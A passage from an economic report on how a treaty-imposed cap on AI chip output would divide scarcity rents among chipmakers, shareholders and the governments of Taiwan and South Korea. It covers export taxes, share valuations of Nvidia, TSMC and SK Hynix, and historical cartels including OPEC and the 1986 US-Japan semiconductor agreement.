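About 60 would stay in Taiwan and 71 in South Korea (this report's own calculation, like all others in this section unless a source is named). Taiwan's government would collect 33 and South Korea's 30, and both would also collect income tax on bonuses and on residents' dividends. About 6 more would go abroad for every ten-percentage-point increase in foreign ownership. SK Hynix's foreign ownership may well rise, since it listed on the Nasdaq in July 2026.

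Taiwan's chip companies pay less than 20 per cent tax on their existing profits because of research tax credits. UDN's *產創投資抵減金額創新高 顯示台版晶片法減稅效果逐漸顯現* (2026) reports that makers of electronic components received NT$35.9 billion in these credits in 2025. But the credits depend on research spending, so they should do little to reduce the tax on a scarcity rent.

The Bank of Korea estimates that South Korean companies will produce 576 trillion won more value in 2026 than the past decade's trend implies, and attributes the excess to the current chip boom. According to Segye Ilbo's *한은 "반도체 호황이 더한 576조원…내년부터 내수 뒷받침"*, the government receives 31 per cent of this, households 7 per cent, and financial institutions and foreign investors together 5 per cent.

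Companies keep the other 57 per cent, which is why so little has gone abroad. This year they are investing less than a fifth of what they keep and holding most of the rest as cash, which ultimately belongs to their shareholders. The foreign share will probably grow, because SK Hynix alone plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

### Exports, growth and tax receipts

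| | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Chips as a share of exports | 35% (July 2026) | 51.8% (November 2026) |
| Economic growth, 2026 forecast | 13.28% | 3.9% |
| Economic growth, 2027 forecast | 6.51% | 4.1% |
| All corporate tax, 2025 | NT$1.15tn | 84.6tn won |
| All corporate tax, 2026 | NT$780bn (first half) | 136.4tn won (forecast) |
| Tax from leading chipmakers, 2026 | TSMC: nearly NT$200bn (May filing) | SK Hynix 7.2tn won, Samsung 4.0tn won (first half) |

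Taiwan's export share comes from figures in Focus Taiwan's *AI boosts Taiwan's July exports; electronics component sales hit high* (2026), and its growth forecasts come from Reuters' *Taiwan's economy expected to grow at its fastest rate* (2026). Its total corporate tax is from UDN's *AI 紅利發威！營所稅今年可望連5年破兆再創新高* (2026). Taiwan keeps individual tax returns secret, so 許's *台積電穩坐「繳稅王」貢獻國庫2000億 鴻海、廣達追不上* estimates TSMC's payment from company accounts. The estimate is more than 50 per cent higher than the 2025 payment, which implies that TSMC paid at most about NT$130 billion that year.

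South Korea's export and growth figures come from Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*, its total corporate tax from The Korea Times, and the two chipmakers' tax payments from The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026). Those payments were 167 per cent higher than the roughly 4.2 trillion won paid a year earlier. 박 reports that the two companies' share of all corporate tax rose from 2.2 per cent in 2024 to 22.7 per cent in the first half of 2026. Most of the tax on this year's profits was still to come. In August, *Semiconductor boom puts Korea on track for record high tax revenue* (Jun, 2026) put the expected addition at more than $35 billion.

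South Korea has become dependent on chips very quickly. Chips made up 28.3 per cent of its exports a year earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's export figures hit record high for six consecutive months* (2025).

Much of Taiwan's growth comes from selling more. Its government expects exports to grow by 24 per cent in 2026 after adjusting for prices, according to Infobae's *Taiwán prevé un crecimiento del PBI del 13,28% en 2026* (2026). South Korea has gained mainly from higher prices. Its national income, before adjusting for inflation, rose 21.8 per cent in the first half of the year. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s chip boom swells national income* (2026) reports that parliament's budget office attributes 15.1 percentage points of this rise to changes in export and import prices.

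A cap would also work by raising prices, but output would fall. If a country exports 80 chips at $150 each instead of 100 at $100, it earns 20 per cent more. Official growth figures measure output at constant prices, so they would show a 20 per cent fall in chip production. A government that accepted a cap might have to explain a recession to voters while the country's income was rising.

### South Korea's argument over its windfall

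On 2 December 2026 South Korea's parliament agreed to set up a Future Fund of 162.3 trillion won, financed by tax revenue from the chip boom. The government plans to pay in revenue above its ten-year growth trend and draw on the fund when revenue falls below that trend (The Korea Times, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*, 2026). Such a fund would be useful under a cap on chip output, because the rent from the cap would end when governments lifted it.

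The opposition People Power Party called the fund a "slush fund" and wanted to repay government debt instead. Local governments objected because the fund would take its money from tax revenue before they received their automatic share. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Budget reaches 825 trillion won after bipartisan deal* (2026), the final deal uses the fund to reduce government borrowing by 17.5 trillion won and gives local governments 15.8 trillion won in support.

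Other politicians want to give some of the money directly to the public. In May Kim Yong-beom, then the president's policy chief, proposed a "national dividend", with Norway's oil fund as a model. The Korea Herald's *Lee aide suggests sharing AI boom tax windfalls through ‘citizen dividend’* reports that he thought South Korea might be moving towards an economy of "structural scarcity and persistent excess profits". He was describing the AI boom, but a cap would produce the same kind of profits.

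South Korea's main share index fell by as much as 5 per cent that day. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *김용범 “AI 시대의 ‘과실’ 초과세수, 국민에 환원돼야”…국민배당금제 제안* reports that Bloomberg linked the fall to Kim's remarks and that the president's office called them his personal opinion. Kim said he wanted to spend the extra revenue from existing taxes, not add a new tax on profits. The Korea Times' *DPK leader floats distributing 'public dividends' using excess tax revenue* (2026) reports that on 30 November the ruling party's leader, Kim Min-seok, took up the idea and proposed a public "K-bonus".

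### Taxing exports

A host state could take much more of the rent by taxing each chip that leaves the country. An export tax normally raises the price and reduces sales, but under a binding cap it need not do either. In the earlier example, a cap of 20 accelerators raises the price to 80, of which 60 is rent. If TSMC held the quotas and Taiwan taxed each processor at 40, TSMC would still keep 20 of the rent on each one, so it would want to sell all 20 processors. The price would stay at 80 because the number of accelerators would not change.

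The tax would also take money that would otherwise go to foreign shareholders. If Taiwan took 50 of TSMC's extra 100 as an export tax and taxed the rest as before, about 80 would stay in Taiwan instead of 60.

Taiwan could use an export tax to offset an unfavourable division of quotas. If Nvidia and AMD held the quotas for finished accelerators, foundries would sell processors at their cost of 5. With output down from 60 to 20, Taiwan's revenue from processors would fall from 300 to 100. But Nvidia and AMD can't use their quotas without processors, so a tax of 30 on each processor would move 600 of the rent from American companies to Taiwan.

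Washington would probably retaliate, and Taiwan depends on American military support. A high tax would also make Samsung's and Intel's factories more attractive. South Korea's trade agreement with the United States forbids taxes on exports to that country unless goods sold at home bear the same tax. But much of South Korea's memory goes to Taiwan first. The Bank of Korea describes Taiwan as the link between South Korean chipmakers and American companies, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026).

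If several states taxed their own stages of the supply chain, they could collect less in total. Suppose there is no cap and chip companies compete until the price equals the cost of 20 plus any taxes. Each state sets the tax that brings it the most revenue, assuming the others leave theirs unchanged.

| States taxing a stage | Tax charged by each | Output | Price | Total tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
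| None | – | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| One | 40 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 |
| Two | 26.7 | 26.7 | 73.3 | 1,422 |
| Three | 20 | 20 | 80 | 1,200 |

This is the double marginalisation problem again, with governments in place of companies, and a cap of 30 would not solve it. At a price of 70, three states could collect 1,500 between them, or 500 each. But if one raised its tax from 16.7 to 23.3, it would collect 544 while output fell to 23.3. The others would respond, and each state would end up collecting 400, with total output at 20. Host states would therefore have to coordinate their taxes as well as their quotas to keep chip output from falling below the cap.

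### America's 25 per cent charge on H200s

The United States has already tried to take a share of the revenue from chip exports. In August 2025 the government asked Nvidia and AMD for 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed sales to China. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the government received 25 per cent. Reason's *Trump Will Let Nvidia Sell Chips to China* argues that the charge could violate the US Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports.

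In January 2026 the administration changed the charge to a 25 per cent tariff on H200s entering the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China. The American government thus claimed a share of the price of a chip whose processor TSMC makes in Taiwan.

Because chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell elsewhere. If it can get $30,000 for an H200 in another country and has to give up a quarter of the Chinese price, it needs $40,000 from a Chinese customer to earn as much. A charge on all destinations, like the export tax in the example, would be harder to avoid.

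The charge can't be raising much now. In its accounts, Nvidia attributes 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue to China, which would be about $2.4 billion in the October quarter. Even if all of that came from chips subject to the charge, a quarter of it would be $600 million. China's government can also reduce revenue from the charge by discouraging purchases, as it did after the August arrangement.

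### Would scarcity make Taiwan safer?

Some Taiwanese leaders think the chip industry protects Taiwan as well as enriching it. In a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, called it a "silicon shield". On this view, other countries have more reason to deter a Chinese attack because they need Taiwan's chips. A cap would strengthen that reason if it made each chip more valuable, though data centres could keep running on the chips they already had.

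Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, drew the opposite conclusion in September 2025. He argued that the United States would be better able to defend Taiwan if it made half of its own chips, because it could not count on getting them from Taiwan in a war. Taiwan's government rejected an even split. Taiwan would lose much more from relocation under a cap. In a growing market, TSMC can build factories in Arizona without closing any in Taiwan, but under a freeze each wafer made in Arizona would mean one fewer made in Taiwan.

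Scarcity could also make Taiwan's factories more tempting to seize. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese government-linked think tank, said China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Captured factories would be hard to run without foreign parts and materials. But if China could get them working, it would gain capacity outside the cap while the rest of the world was short of chips.

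### What host states would lose

A cap would reduce investment even if it raised profits. Forecasters expect Samsung and SK Hynix to increase their capital spending from 75 trillion won in 2025 to 120 trillion in 2026 and 150 trillion in 2027, according to 유 in *삼전닉스 주가 말고 반도체 가격을 보라”…한은 총재가 성장률 자신한 이유*. A freeze on all chips would remove much of the reason for that increase, and a freeze on accelerators alone would remove part of it. South Korea imports about 60 per cent of its chipmaking equipment, so the states that make the equipment would bear some of the loss.

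Construction workers and local suppliers would lose work, while the rent would go mostly to shareholders, governments and a small group of well-paid staff. Chipmaking provided 16.7 per cent of the value added by South Korean manufacturing in 2024 but only 5 per cent of its jobs, according to The Korea Times' *Chipmaking accounts for over 10% of Korea's manufacturing output in 2024* (2026).

The Korea Times' *Chip-driven growth could fuel Dutch disease risks* (2026) reports that the Bank of Korea already worries about a "semiconductor Dutch disease", in which a booming chip industry draws workers and capital from other industries and makes them less competitive. A cap could reduce this problem by limiting expansion, but South Korea's government would still depend on chip profits for revenue. In the last slump, its corporate tax receipts fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion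 in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (2026). Under the MIRI draft treaty, the United States and China could cause a similar fall by tightening the cap too far.

Taiwan's statistics office treats stricter American regulation of AI as a threat to the economy, listing it among the uncertainties around its 2027 growth forecast, according to Wagner (2026), in *Taiwan erwartet durch KI-Boom stärkstes Wachstum seit fast 50 Jahren*.

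## What share prices already assume about growth

A cap could raise a chip company's profit but lower its share price, because shareholders have often paid in advance for growth that the cap would prevent. Calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

### Splitting a share price in two

A share is worth the money its owner expects to receive from it, reduced to allow for waiting and risk. The yearly return that investors require is called the discount rate. If a company earned the same amount every year forever and paid it all out, its shares would be worth

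value without growth = yearly earnings per share / discount rate

Anything investors pay above this is for expected growth.

Nvidia's shares closed at $155.46 on 17 November 2026, according to *NVIDIA Q3-Zahlen* (2026), an article on a German stock portal. The next day's close and percentage change, reported in finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 18* (2026), imply the same price. That evening Nvidia reported quarterly earnings of $2.70 a share, which is $10.80 at an annual rate.

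| Discount rate | Value without growth | Left for growth | Share of the price | Rise in chip prices that would replace growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $135 | $20 | 13% | 10% |
| 10% | $108 | $47 | 31% | 29% |
| 12% | $90 | $65 | 42% | 49% |

The last column shows how much Nvidia would have to raise its prices to justify the $155.46 if its output never grew again. It assumes costs stay the same, suppliers get none of the extra money, and Nvidia pays 16 per cent tax on it, the rate given in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

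This calculation is unreliable because it uses earnings from a single record quarter. If it instead used Nvidia's adjusted earnings from the previous quarter, $2.22 a share, growth would make up 43 per cent of the price at a 10 per cent discount rate, rather than 31 per cent.

The share price is just as unstable. According to *Nvidia Aktie*, it reached a record of $239.24 on 6 October, then fell to $125.53 before jumping by 31 per cent to $165.05 on 23 November. With earnings of $10.80 a share, growth accounts for 55 per cent of the highest of these prices and 14 per cent of the lowest. Much of the movement had little to do with demand for chips. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November over a personal scandal, and the price jumped when the board reinstated him. By 1 December it was $156.67, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Price Up 2.7%*.

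### Nvidia's forecast and the cost of a freeze

On 1 December Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, repeated the company's forecast of 75 per cent revenue growth in fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). In August she had told investors that the five largest cloud companies would raise their capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027.

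Investors seem to have paid for much less growth than that. Analysts expect Nvidia to earn $9.60 a share in the current fiscal year, according to MarketBeat. If earnings then rose by 70 per cent, slightly less than revenue because Nvidia expects a lower gross margin, they would reach $16.32 a share. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a company that earned this much every year, with no further growth, would be worth $163 a share, more than Nvidia's price on 17 November.

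Investors may doubt the forecast or require a higher return. They may also expect profits to rise for a few years and then fall. In that case, the 31 per cent in the table is the value of the rise minus the cost of the later fall. A cap would prevent the rise, but if it kept chips scarce, it might also prevent some of the fall.

Suppose governments freeze Nvidia's output at its fiscal 2027 level, and that the forecast 75 per cent growth would have come entirely from selling more chips. To earn as much gross profit in fiscal 2028 as it would have without the freeze, Nvidia would have to raise prices by the lost growth multiplied by its gross margin, or about 56 per cent. If the elasticity of demand is one, the freeze would raise prices by 75 per cent, so Nvidia would gain. It would break even at an elasticity of about 1.25. Some of the forecast growth will come from price increases Nvidia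 already plans, so the additional increase it would need is smaller than 56 per cent.

A second year of equally fast growth would be much harder to make up for with higher chip prices, which would have to reach about 2.5 times their original level. Customers would probably cut back far more at that point. A manager who expects several years of rapid growth should therefore require a much larger price rise from a cap than a shareholder who paid $155.46, for whom a lasting rise of 29 per cent might be enough.

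Suppose TSMC's output would otherwise have grown by 30 per cent. At its gross margin of 66 per cent, it would have to raise its prices by 20 per cent to make up for a freeze, or by less if it expected slower growth. If TSMC earned its third-quarter profit of $23.9 billion every quarter forever, it would be worth about $956 billion at a 10 per cent discount rate. If its market value were $1.5 trillion, growth would account for 36 per cent of that value.

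A freeze would also save TSMC cash. The company already deducts depreciation on its existing factories from its profits, but it spends additional money on building new ones. If it stopped expanding, it could pay that money to shareholders.

### Why SK Hynix's shares look cheap

SK Hynix closed at 1,487,000 won a share on the day it reported its third-quarter results, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The company announced a dividend of 20,000 won a share, or 14 trillion won in total. That implies about 700 million shares, which were worth about 1,041 trillion won at the closing price.

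Its net profit is a poor guide to future earnings, so this calculation uses its quarterly operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, less 27.5 per cent for tax. That comes to about 242 trillion won a year, or 345,000 won a share. At a 10 per cent discount rate and with no growth, each share would be worth 3.45 million won, more than twice its price. With the much lower net profit, the value would be 2.27 million won, still above the price.

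Investors apparently expect memory profits to fade. At a 10 per cent discount rate, SK Hynix's share price is consistent with current profits lasting about four years and four months, until early 2031, and then falling permanently to their level in the third quarter of 2025. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, so investors may be no more pessimistic than the company.

If this reading is right, a lasting cap could be worth a great deal to shareholders. Suppose it cut SK Hynix's yearly profit by 40 per cent but made the remaining 60 per cent permanent. At the same discount rate, the shares would be worth 39 per cent more.

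The reaction to the third-quarter results supports the idea that investors care how long the shortage lasts. SK Hynix said its DRAM and high-bandwidth memory were effectively sold out through 2029, whereas chipmakers had been predicting a shortage through 2028. Its shares rose 10.9 per cent that day, about as much as nine more months of boom would add in the example. The rise may also reflect SK Hynix's profit, which beat analysts' forecasts, and the roughly 100 trillion won in dividends and share buybacks it had announced. But Samsung's shares rose 9 per cent on the same day, which SK Hynix's payouts can't explain.

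Risk could also make the shares cheap, though probably not by itself. If profits stayed at their current level, investors would have to require a return of 23 per cent a year to justify the price. A more moderate required return of 15 per cent would imply that they expect the boom to last more than six years. Shareholders may also have doubted that the company would pay out its profits. If so, the new payout plan, worth almost a tenth of its market value, should help.

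A cyclical peak is a more serious problem for the argument that a cap would help. A cap on memory could prevent a glut caused by new factories, but not a slump caused by AI companies no longer buying. The low share price could reflect investors' fear of either.

The effect also depends on the type of cap. If the cap applied to accelerators, memory makers could switch their spare capacity to ordinary memory, which might bring forward the fall in profits that investors already expect.

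### How shares react to news

Nvidia first forecast growth of 70 per cent for fiscal 2028 in August, when analysts had expected 44 per cent (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). The forecast implied 18 per cent more revenue than analysts had expected, but the shares rose only about 4 per cent in after-hours trading. Nvidia also lowered its margin forecast in the same announcement, and investors may already have expected more growth than analysts did.

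After-hours moves can also reverse quickly. Nvidia's shares rose 4.8 per cent on the evening of 17 November, after it raised the forecast to 75 per cent, but closed the next day 2.9 per cent below the previous close.

That evening Nvidia also said it would stop shipping its licensed chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). On the day Nvidia's shares fell, AMD's rose by 5.3 per cent and Broadcom's by 3.7 per cent, so investors seem to have been worried about Nvidia in particular rather than the whole industry. Similarly, on 12 November, when Huang resigned, Nvidia had closed 4.3 per cent lower while AMD and Broadcom had each gained more than 4 per cent, according to The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Slips To 13th Position On Forbes Rich List*.

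The reaction to new American export limits is particularly hard to interpret. From 19 November, exporters needed licences to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to *US-Exportregeln für KI-Chips* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent over that day and the next, then more than recovered on 23 November, although the licence rule remained. Huang's absence may have caused most of the fall. But finanzen.at's *NVIDIA-Aktie tiefer* (2026) reports that President Trump had personally intervened to bring him back, so investors may also have taken Huang's return as a sign that export policy would soften.

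Chip shares fell more broadly on 24 November, as support grew in Congress for tighter export controls. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) reports that a fund of chip companies' shares lost 8.3 per cent and Nvidia lost 5.9 per cent. This is closer to how investors might respond to a limit on the whole industry, but they were also worried about tariffs, and Nvidia's shares had just jumped 31 per cent.

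Even a clear reaction to export limits would be weak evidence about a cap, because under a cap Nvidia could not make up for lost sales by selling to other countries. Nvidia kept its 75 per cent forecast despite the new export rules.

Fears of an AI slowdown also hurt Nvidia's shares in November, according to Hindustan Times' *'We've got this'*. Their effect hints at how investors might react to a pause in AI development, though it is hard to separate from the effect of the scandal. Chip shares could fall on news of a pause, which would reduce demand for chips, but rise on news of a cap, which by itself would reduce supply.

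If governments proposed a cap, comparing the shares of chip companies with those of their equipment suppliers would be more informative than watching Nvidia's alone. If SK Hynix and Nvidia rose while the equipment makers ASML and Lam fell, investors would probably expect scarcity rent. If all four fell, investors would probably expect weaker demand or a cap too tight for producers to profit from.

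### Pay that depends on the share price

Technology companies often pay managers and staff partly in shares. Typically, the company promises a fixed number of shares and delivers them in instalments. Suppose Nvidia promises an engineer 1,000 shares when the price is $155, and delivers a quarter of them at the end of each of the next four years. If the price doesn't change, the shares will be worth a total of $155,000 on delivery. If it rises by 20 per cent a year, they will be worth about $250,000.

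Huang has much more at stake. He owns about 3.5 per cent of Nvidia, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Sinks 8% to $159 After Jensen Huang Resigns*. His holding was worth about $132 billion at the company's market value on 1 December, so a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost him about $13 billion.

People paid in shares would gain from a cap that raised the share price, even if their company stopped growing. But investors would pay much less for a scarcity rent they expected to end soon than for a permanent one. At a 10 per cent discount rate, an extra $5 a year in earnings per share is worth $50 if it lasts forever and only about $12 if it lasts three years. Managers who expected governments to lift the cap soon would have good reason to prefer growth.

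South Korean chip workers whose bonuses are a share of this year's profit would gain from a cap as soon as it raised profits, even if investors expected the gain to be temporary. SK Hynix is also setting aside 10 trillion won of its share buyback for employee pay, which will give staff a larger stake in how long high profits last.

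## Who kept the gains in past government-sanctioned cartels

Producers have seldom kept the whole gain from a government limit on output for long. Lobbying, cheating, excess capacity and new entry reduce it, a process economists call rent dissipation. Calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

### How a rent disappears

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that companies spend money to win a monopoly or a tariff, and that the people who would pay for it spend money to stop them. Anne Krueger, who named this "rent-seeking" in 1974, pointed to governments that gave out import licences in proportion to factory capacity, which gave companies a reason to build factories they didn't need. She estimated that the rents created by India's economic controls were worth about 7 per cent of national income in 1964.

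Richard Posner described the extreme case in 1975. If ten companies each have an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth $1 million, each will spend up to $100,000 trying to get it, and together they will spend its entire value. Less is wasted when there are fewer contestants. In the contest model used earlier, two companies spend half the prize between them, while ten would spend 90 per cent. Each stage of the AI chip industry has only a few large companies, so they should lose less than in Posner's case, particularly if governments base quotas on old records that nobody can change.

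Even a rent that survives may not benefit later owners. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, argued that the value of a government privilege is built into asset prices. If a quota earns its owner $10,000 of scarcity rent a year forever, and investors require a 10 per cent return, the quota is worth $100,000. A company that receives it free gains that amount, but a company that buys it later earns only the 10 per cent it could earn elsewhere. If the government then abolishes the quota, the buyer loses $100,000. Someone who bought Nvidia shares after a cap had raised their price would be in the same position.

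This makes such schemes hard to end. *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (Kay, 2004) argued that New York could not deregulate its taxis because owner-drivers had put their savings into licences. Dublin eased a shortage by giving new licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers. A government could loosen a chip cap gradually in the same way, by giving extra quotas to existing quota owners. Quota owners' resistance would help keep a cap in place while AI remained dangerous, but it would also delay the cap's removal afterwards.

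### Oil limits in Texas and OPEC

After prospectors found the huge East Texas oilfield in 1930, the price of oil there fell from about a dollar a barrel to around ten cents. The Texas Railroad Commission, a state regulator, responded by limiting output. Many large oil companies supported the limits, but many small producers in East Texas ignored them, and in 1931 the governor sent soldiers to shut down the wells. Producers kept smuggling "hot oil" until a 1935 federal law banned shipping it across state lines. By then the price was back to about a dollar.

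The Texas Railroad Commission gave each well a production allowance, so owners could get a larger share by drilling more wells, even where the existing ones could have pumped all the oil. This is a form of the excess capacity Krueger described. By the early 1960s, the commission let many wells produce for only about eight days a month. Foreign oil also threatened the American price, so the federal government limited imports in 1959. The Texas limits stopped restricting output in 1972, when demand had grown enough for the commission to allow full production. Landowners had collected much of the gain from the limits through royalties and higher prices for drilling rights.

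OPEC's founders had studied the Texas commission. OPEC's members are states, most of which produce oil through national companies, so their governments collect nearly all the rent. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974 after Arab producers cut output, but OPEC did not set formal quotas until 1982. By then high prices had paid for new fields outside OPEC, in the North Sea and Alaska.

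OPEC has no regulator that can punish members for overproducing. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that its main members together exceeded their quotas 96 per cent of the time between 1982 and 2009, by about a tenth on average. In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia supported the price by cutting its output by more than half while others overproduced. When it gave up and raised production, the price fell from nearly $30 a barrel in late 1985 to around $10 in 1986. Several members also sharply raised the oil reserves they reported in the 1980s, when larger reserves strengthened a member's claim to a larger quota.

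### Japan's limit on car exports

Under pressure from Washington, Japan agreed in 1981 to ship no more than 1.68 million cars a year to the United States, a type of limit economists call a voluntary export restraint. It raised the limit to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985. Ford and the American car workers' union had asked for protection, but the Japanese carmakers had not.

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, divided the limit on car exports to the United States among Japanese carmakers according to past sales, so the carmakers kept the extra profit that scarcity created. If the United States had used a tariff instead, its government would have collected that money. Robert Crandall of the Brookings Institution estimated that by 1983 the limit had added about $1,000 to the price of a Japanese car and about $400 to that of an American one. American carmakers earned record profits in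 1984, though the end of a recession also helped.

The limit applied to the number of cars, so Japanese companies exported larger and better-equipped ones. The economist Robert Feenstra attributed about two-thirds of the initial price rise to such improvements. A cap on the number of chips would similarly encourage designers to make each chip more powerful.

The gain shrank within a few years. Honda, Nissan and Toyota began making cars in the United States, where the limit did not apply, and South Korea's Hyundai entered the American market in 1986. By the late 1980s Japan was exporting fewer cars than the limit allowed.

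Foreign producers can gain more than the industry that asked for protection. A 1984 US Federal Trade Commission staff study, described in the Cato Institute's *Does protection really protect*, estimated that a steel import quota would bring foreign producers $557 million a year and American producers $428 million.

### How a limit can soften competition

A limit can raise prices even if it lets every company sell as much as before. *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices* (Krishna, 1985) models a home company and a foreign company that sell similar products and compete on price. Without a limit, each keeps its price down because customers would otherwise switch to the other. If the foreign company may not sell more than it already does, it can't take the customers who want to leave when the home company raises its price. The home company can therefore charge more, which lets the foreign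 company charge more too.

In her numerical example, each company starts with a price of 5, sales of 7.5 and a profit of 37.5. The table shows what happens when a government limits the foreign company to 7.5, the amount it was already selling. The figures are worked out from her equations.

| | Price | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies, no limit | 5 | 37.5 |
| Home company, with the limit | 7 about a fifth of the time, otherwise 5.2 | 40.8 |
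| Foreign company, with the limit | 5.7 | 38.9 |

The home company can't charge 7 all the time, because the foreign company would then raise its price to 6.3 and the home company would earn more by undercutting it. Harris (1984), in *Why Voluntary Export Restraints are 'Voluntary'*, similarly argued that the limit turns the home company into a price leader that its rival follows. Exporters may therefore accept a restraint willingly. *Protectionist policies as the regulation of international industry* describes such restraints as export cartels that the foreign government monitors. Governments talk about the struggling home industry instead of the gains to producers on both sides, because they don't want to appear to approve international collusion.

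Later economists found that the result depends on how companies compete. In the Cournot model used earlier, companies take their rivals' output as fixed, so a limit at the current level changes nothing. But Dockner and Haug (1991), in *The Closed-Loop Motive for Voluntary Export Restraints*, showed that such a limit can raise every company's profit if companies respond to one another over time. Bjorksten (1994), in *Voluntary Import Expansions and Voluntary Export Restraints in an Oligopoly Model*, instead found that an export restraint makes the exporting country worse off in a model where companies build capacity first and set prices afterwards.

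Bjorksten's assumption fits chipmaking better, since companies commit to factories years in advance. While chips are scarce, AMD can't take many customers from Nvidia even without a cap, so a cap would do little to reduce competition between them. It would do more once supply had caught up, when fixed quotas would assure each company that its rivals couldn't expand. Tradable quotas would give less assurance, because AMD could buy more quota and use it to win customers.

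Krishna (1988), in *What Do Voluntary Export Restraints Do?*, found no such effect when two companies make products that customers use together. A limit could therefore soften competition between Nvidia and AMD, or between SK Hynix and Samsung. It would not ease the bargaining between Nvidia and SK Hynix, because an accelerator needs both their products.

### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

The closest precedent for a chip cap is an agreement between the United States and Japan on memory chips. In 1985 a glut of DRAM chips caused prices to collapse. American memory makers lost $2 billion in 1985 and 1986, and Japanese makers reportedly lost $4 billion, according to Tech Monitor. By the end of 1985, Micron and Texas Instruments were the only American companies still making DRAM for sale to others.

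Micron accused Japanese companies of dumping, or selling below a fair price, and the American industry association complained that Japan was closed to foreign chips. The US Commerce Department then opened its own dumping case without waiting for a request from the industry. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) describes how the threat of high import duties pushed Japan into an agreement in the summer of 1986. Each Japanese company would charge at least a minimum price in the United States, which the Commerce Department calculated every quarter from the company's costs. Japan also agreed to monitor prices in other countries. A secret letter recorded that the American industry expected to win slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market.

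The minimum prices tended to exceed current costs because each quarter's price was based on costs from two quarters earlier, as Flamm (1993) explains in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*. The industry's rule of thumb was that the cost of a memory chip fell by 28 per cent every time total production to date doubled. If costs fell by 10 per cent a quarter, the minimum price would be 23 per cent above the current cost. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the pricing rule guaranteed memory makers above-normal profits, and that about 90 per cent of them were Japanese.

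#### Making companies produce less

Minimum prices were hard to maintain while companies had surplus chips. The American price of a common memory chip, the 256K DRAM, almost doubled in the autumn of 1986, but prices elsewhere stayed low. Traders bought chips in Asia and smuggled them into the United States through Canada or Mexico. Irwin reports that about 25,000 chips fit in the boot of a car, so a price difference of $2 could make one trip worth more than $40,000.

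MITI tried to raise prices by reducing supply. It had no legal power to order production cuts, so it published forecasts as guidance, and it could delay the export licences of companies that ignored them. In February 1987 it recommended a 10 per cent cut in output. The American industry association had demanded the higher prices that the cut was supposed to achieve, but it accused MITI of creating artificial shortages, a criticism that Irwin calls "baffling".

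American sanctions gave MITI more control over the Japanese industry. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods because, his administration said, Japan was not keeping to the agreement. Japanese companies then followed MITI's guidance more closely. MITI also guided their investment, reportedly into 1988, so they had less capacity when demand for computers recovered.

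A severe shortage followed. American prices for immediate delivery roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988, according to Flamm. The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, though memory chips normally get much cheaper as they age.

The agreement's contribution to this rise is disputed. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to the surge in demand, alongside the production cuts. By late 1987 market prices were well above the official minimums, so the minimums can't have been holding prices up directly. Flamm lists three possible causes, which may have acted together: companies misjudged demand and their own production, MITI's guidance held back output and capacity, or producers colluded. American producers blamed collusion, and argued that Japanese companies had sold cheaply to drive out competitors before raising prices. Flamm replies that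 the first output cuts of 1985 followed political pressure and came before most American companies left the market.

EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, were subject to the same system of minimum prices, but their price did not jump in 1988. Irwin explains that American companies had never stopped making EPROMs, and that Japanese companies had a much smaller share of the market and so less power over the price. The agreement therefore seems to have raised prices most where the companies it restrained made most of the world's supply.

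#### Who gained

Japanese companies gained most. Analysts whom Irwin cites estimated that these companies made $1.2 billion in profit on the newer 1M DRAM alone in 1988. Among American producers, Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and DRAM provided as much as 60 per cent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988.

Irwin also reports a rough estimate by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that foreign producers gained $835 million and American producers $260 million, while American buyers lost $1.2 billion. By that estimate, about three-quarters of the producers' gain went to foreign companies, and American buyers lost about $4.60 for every dollar that American producers gained.

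Higher prices did not bring other American companies back into DRAM. Several of them planned a joint venture called U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 because it lacked money and large buyers such as Apple would not promise to buy its chips.

#### From government guidance to private cooperation

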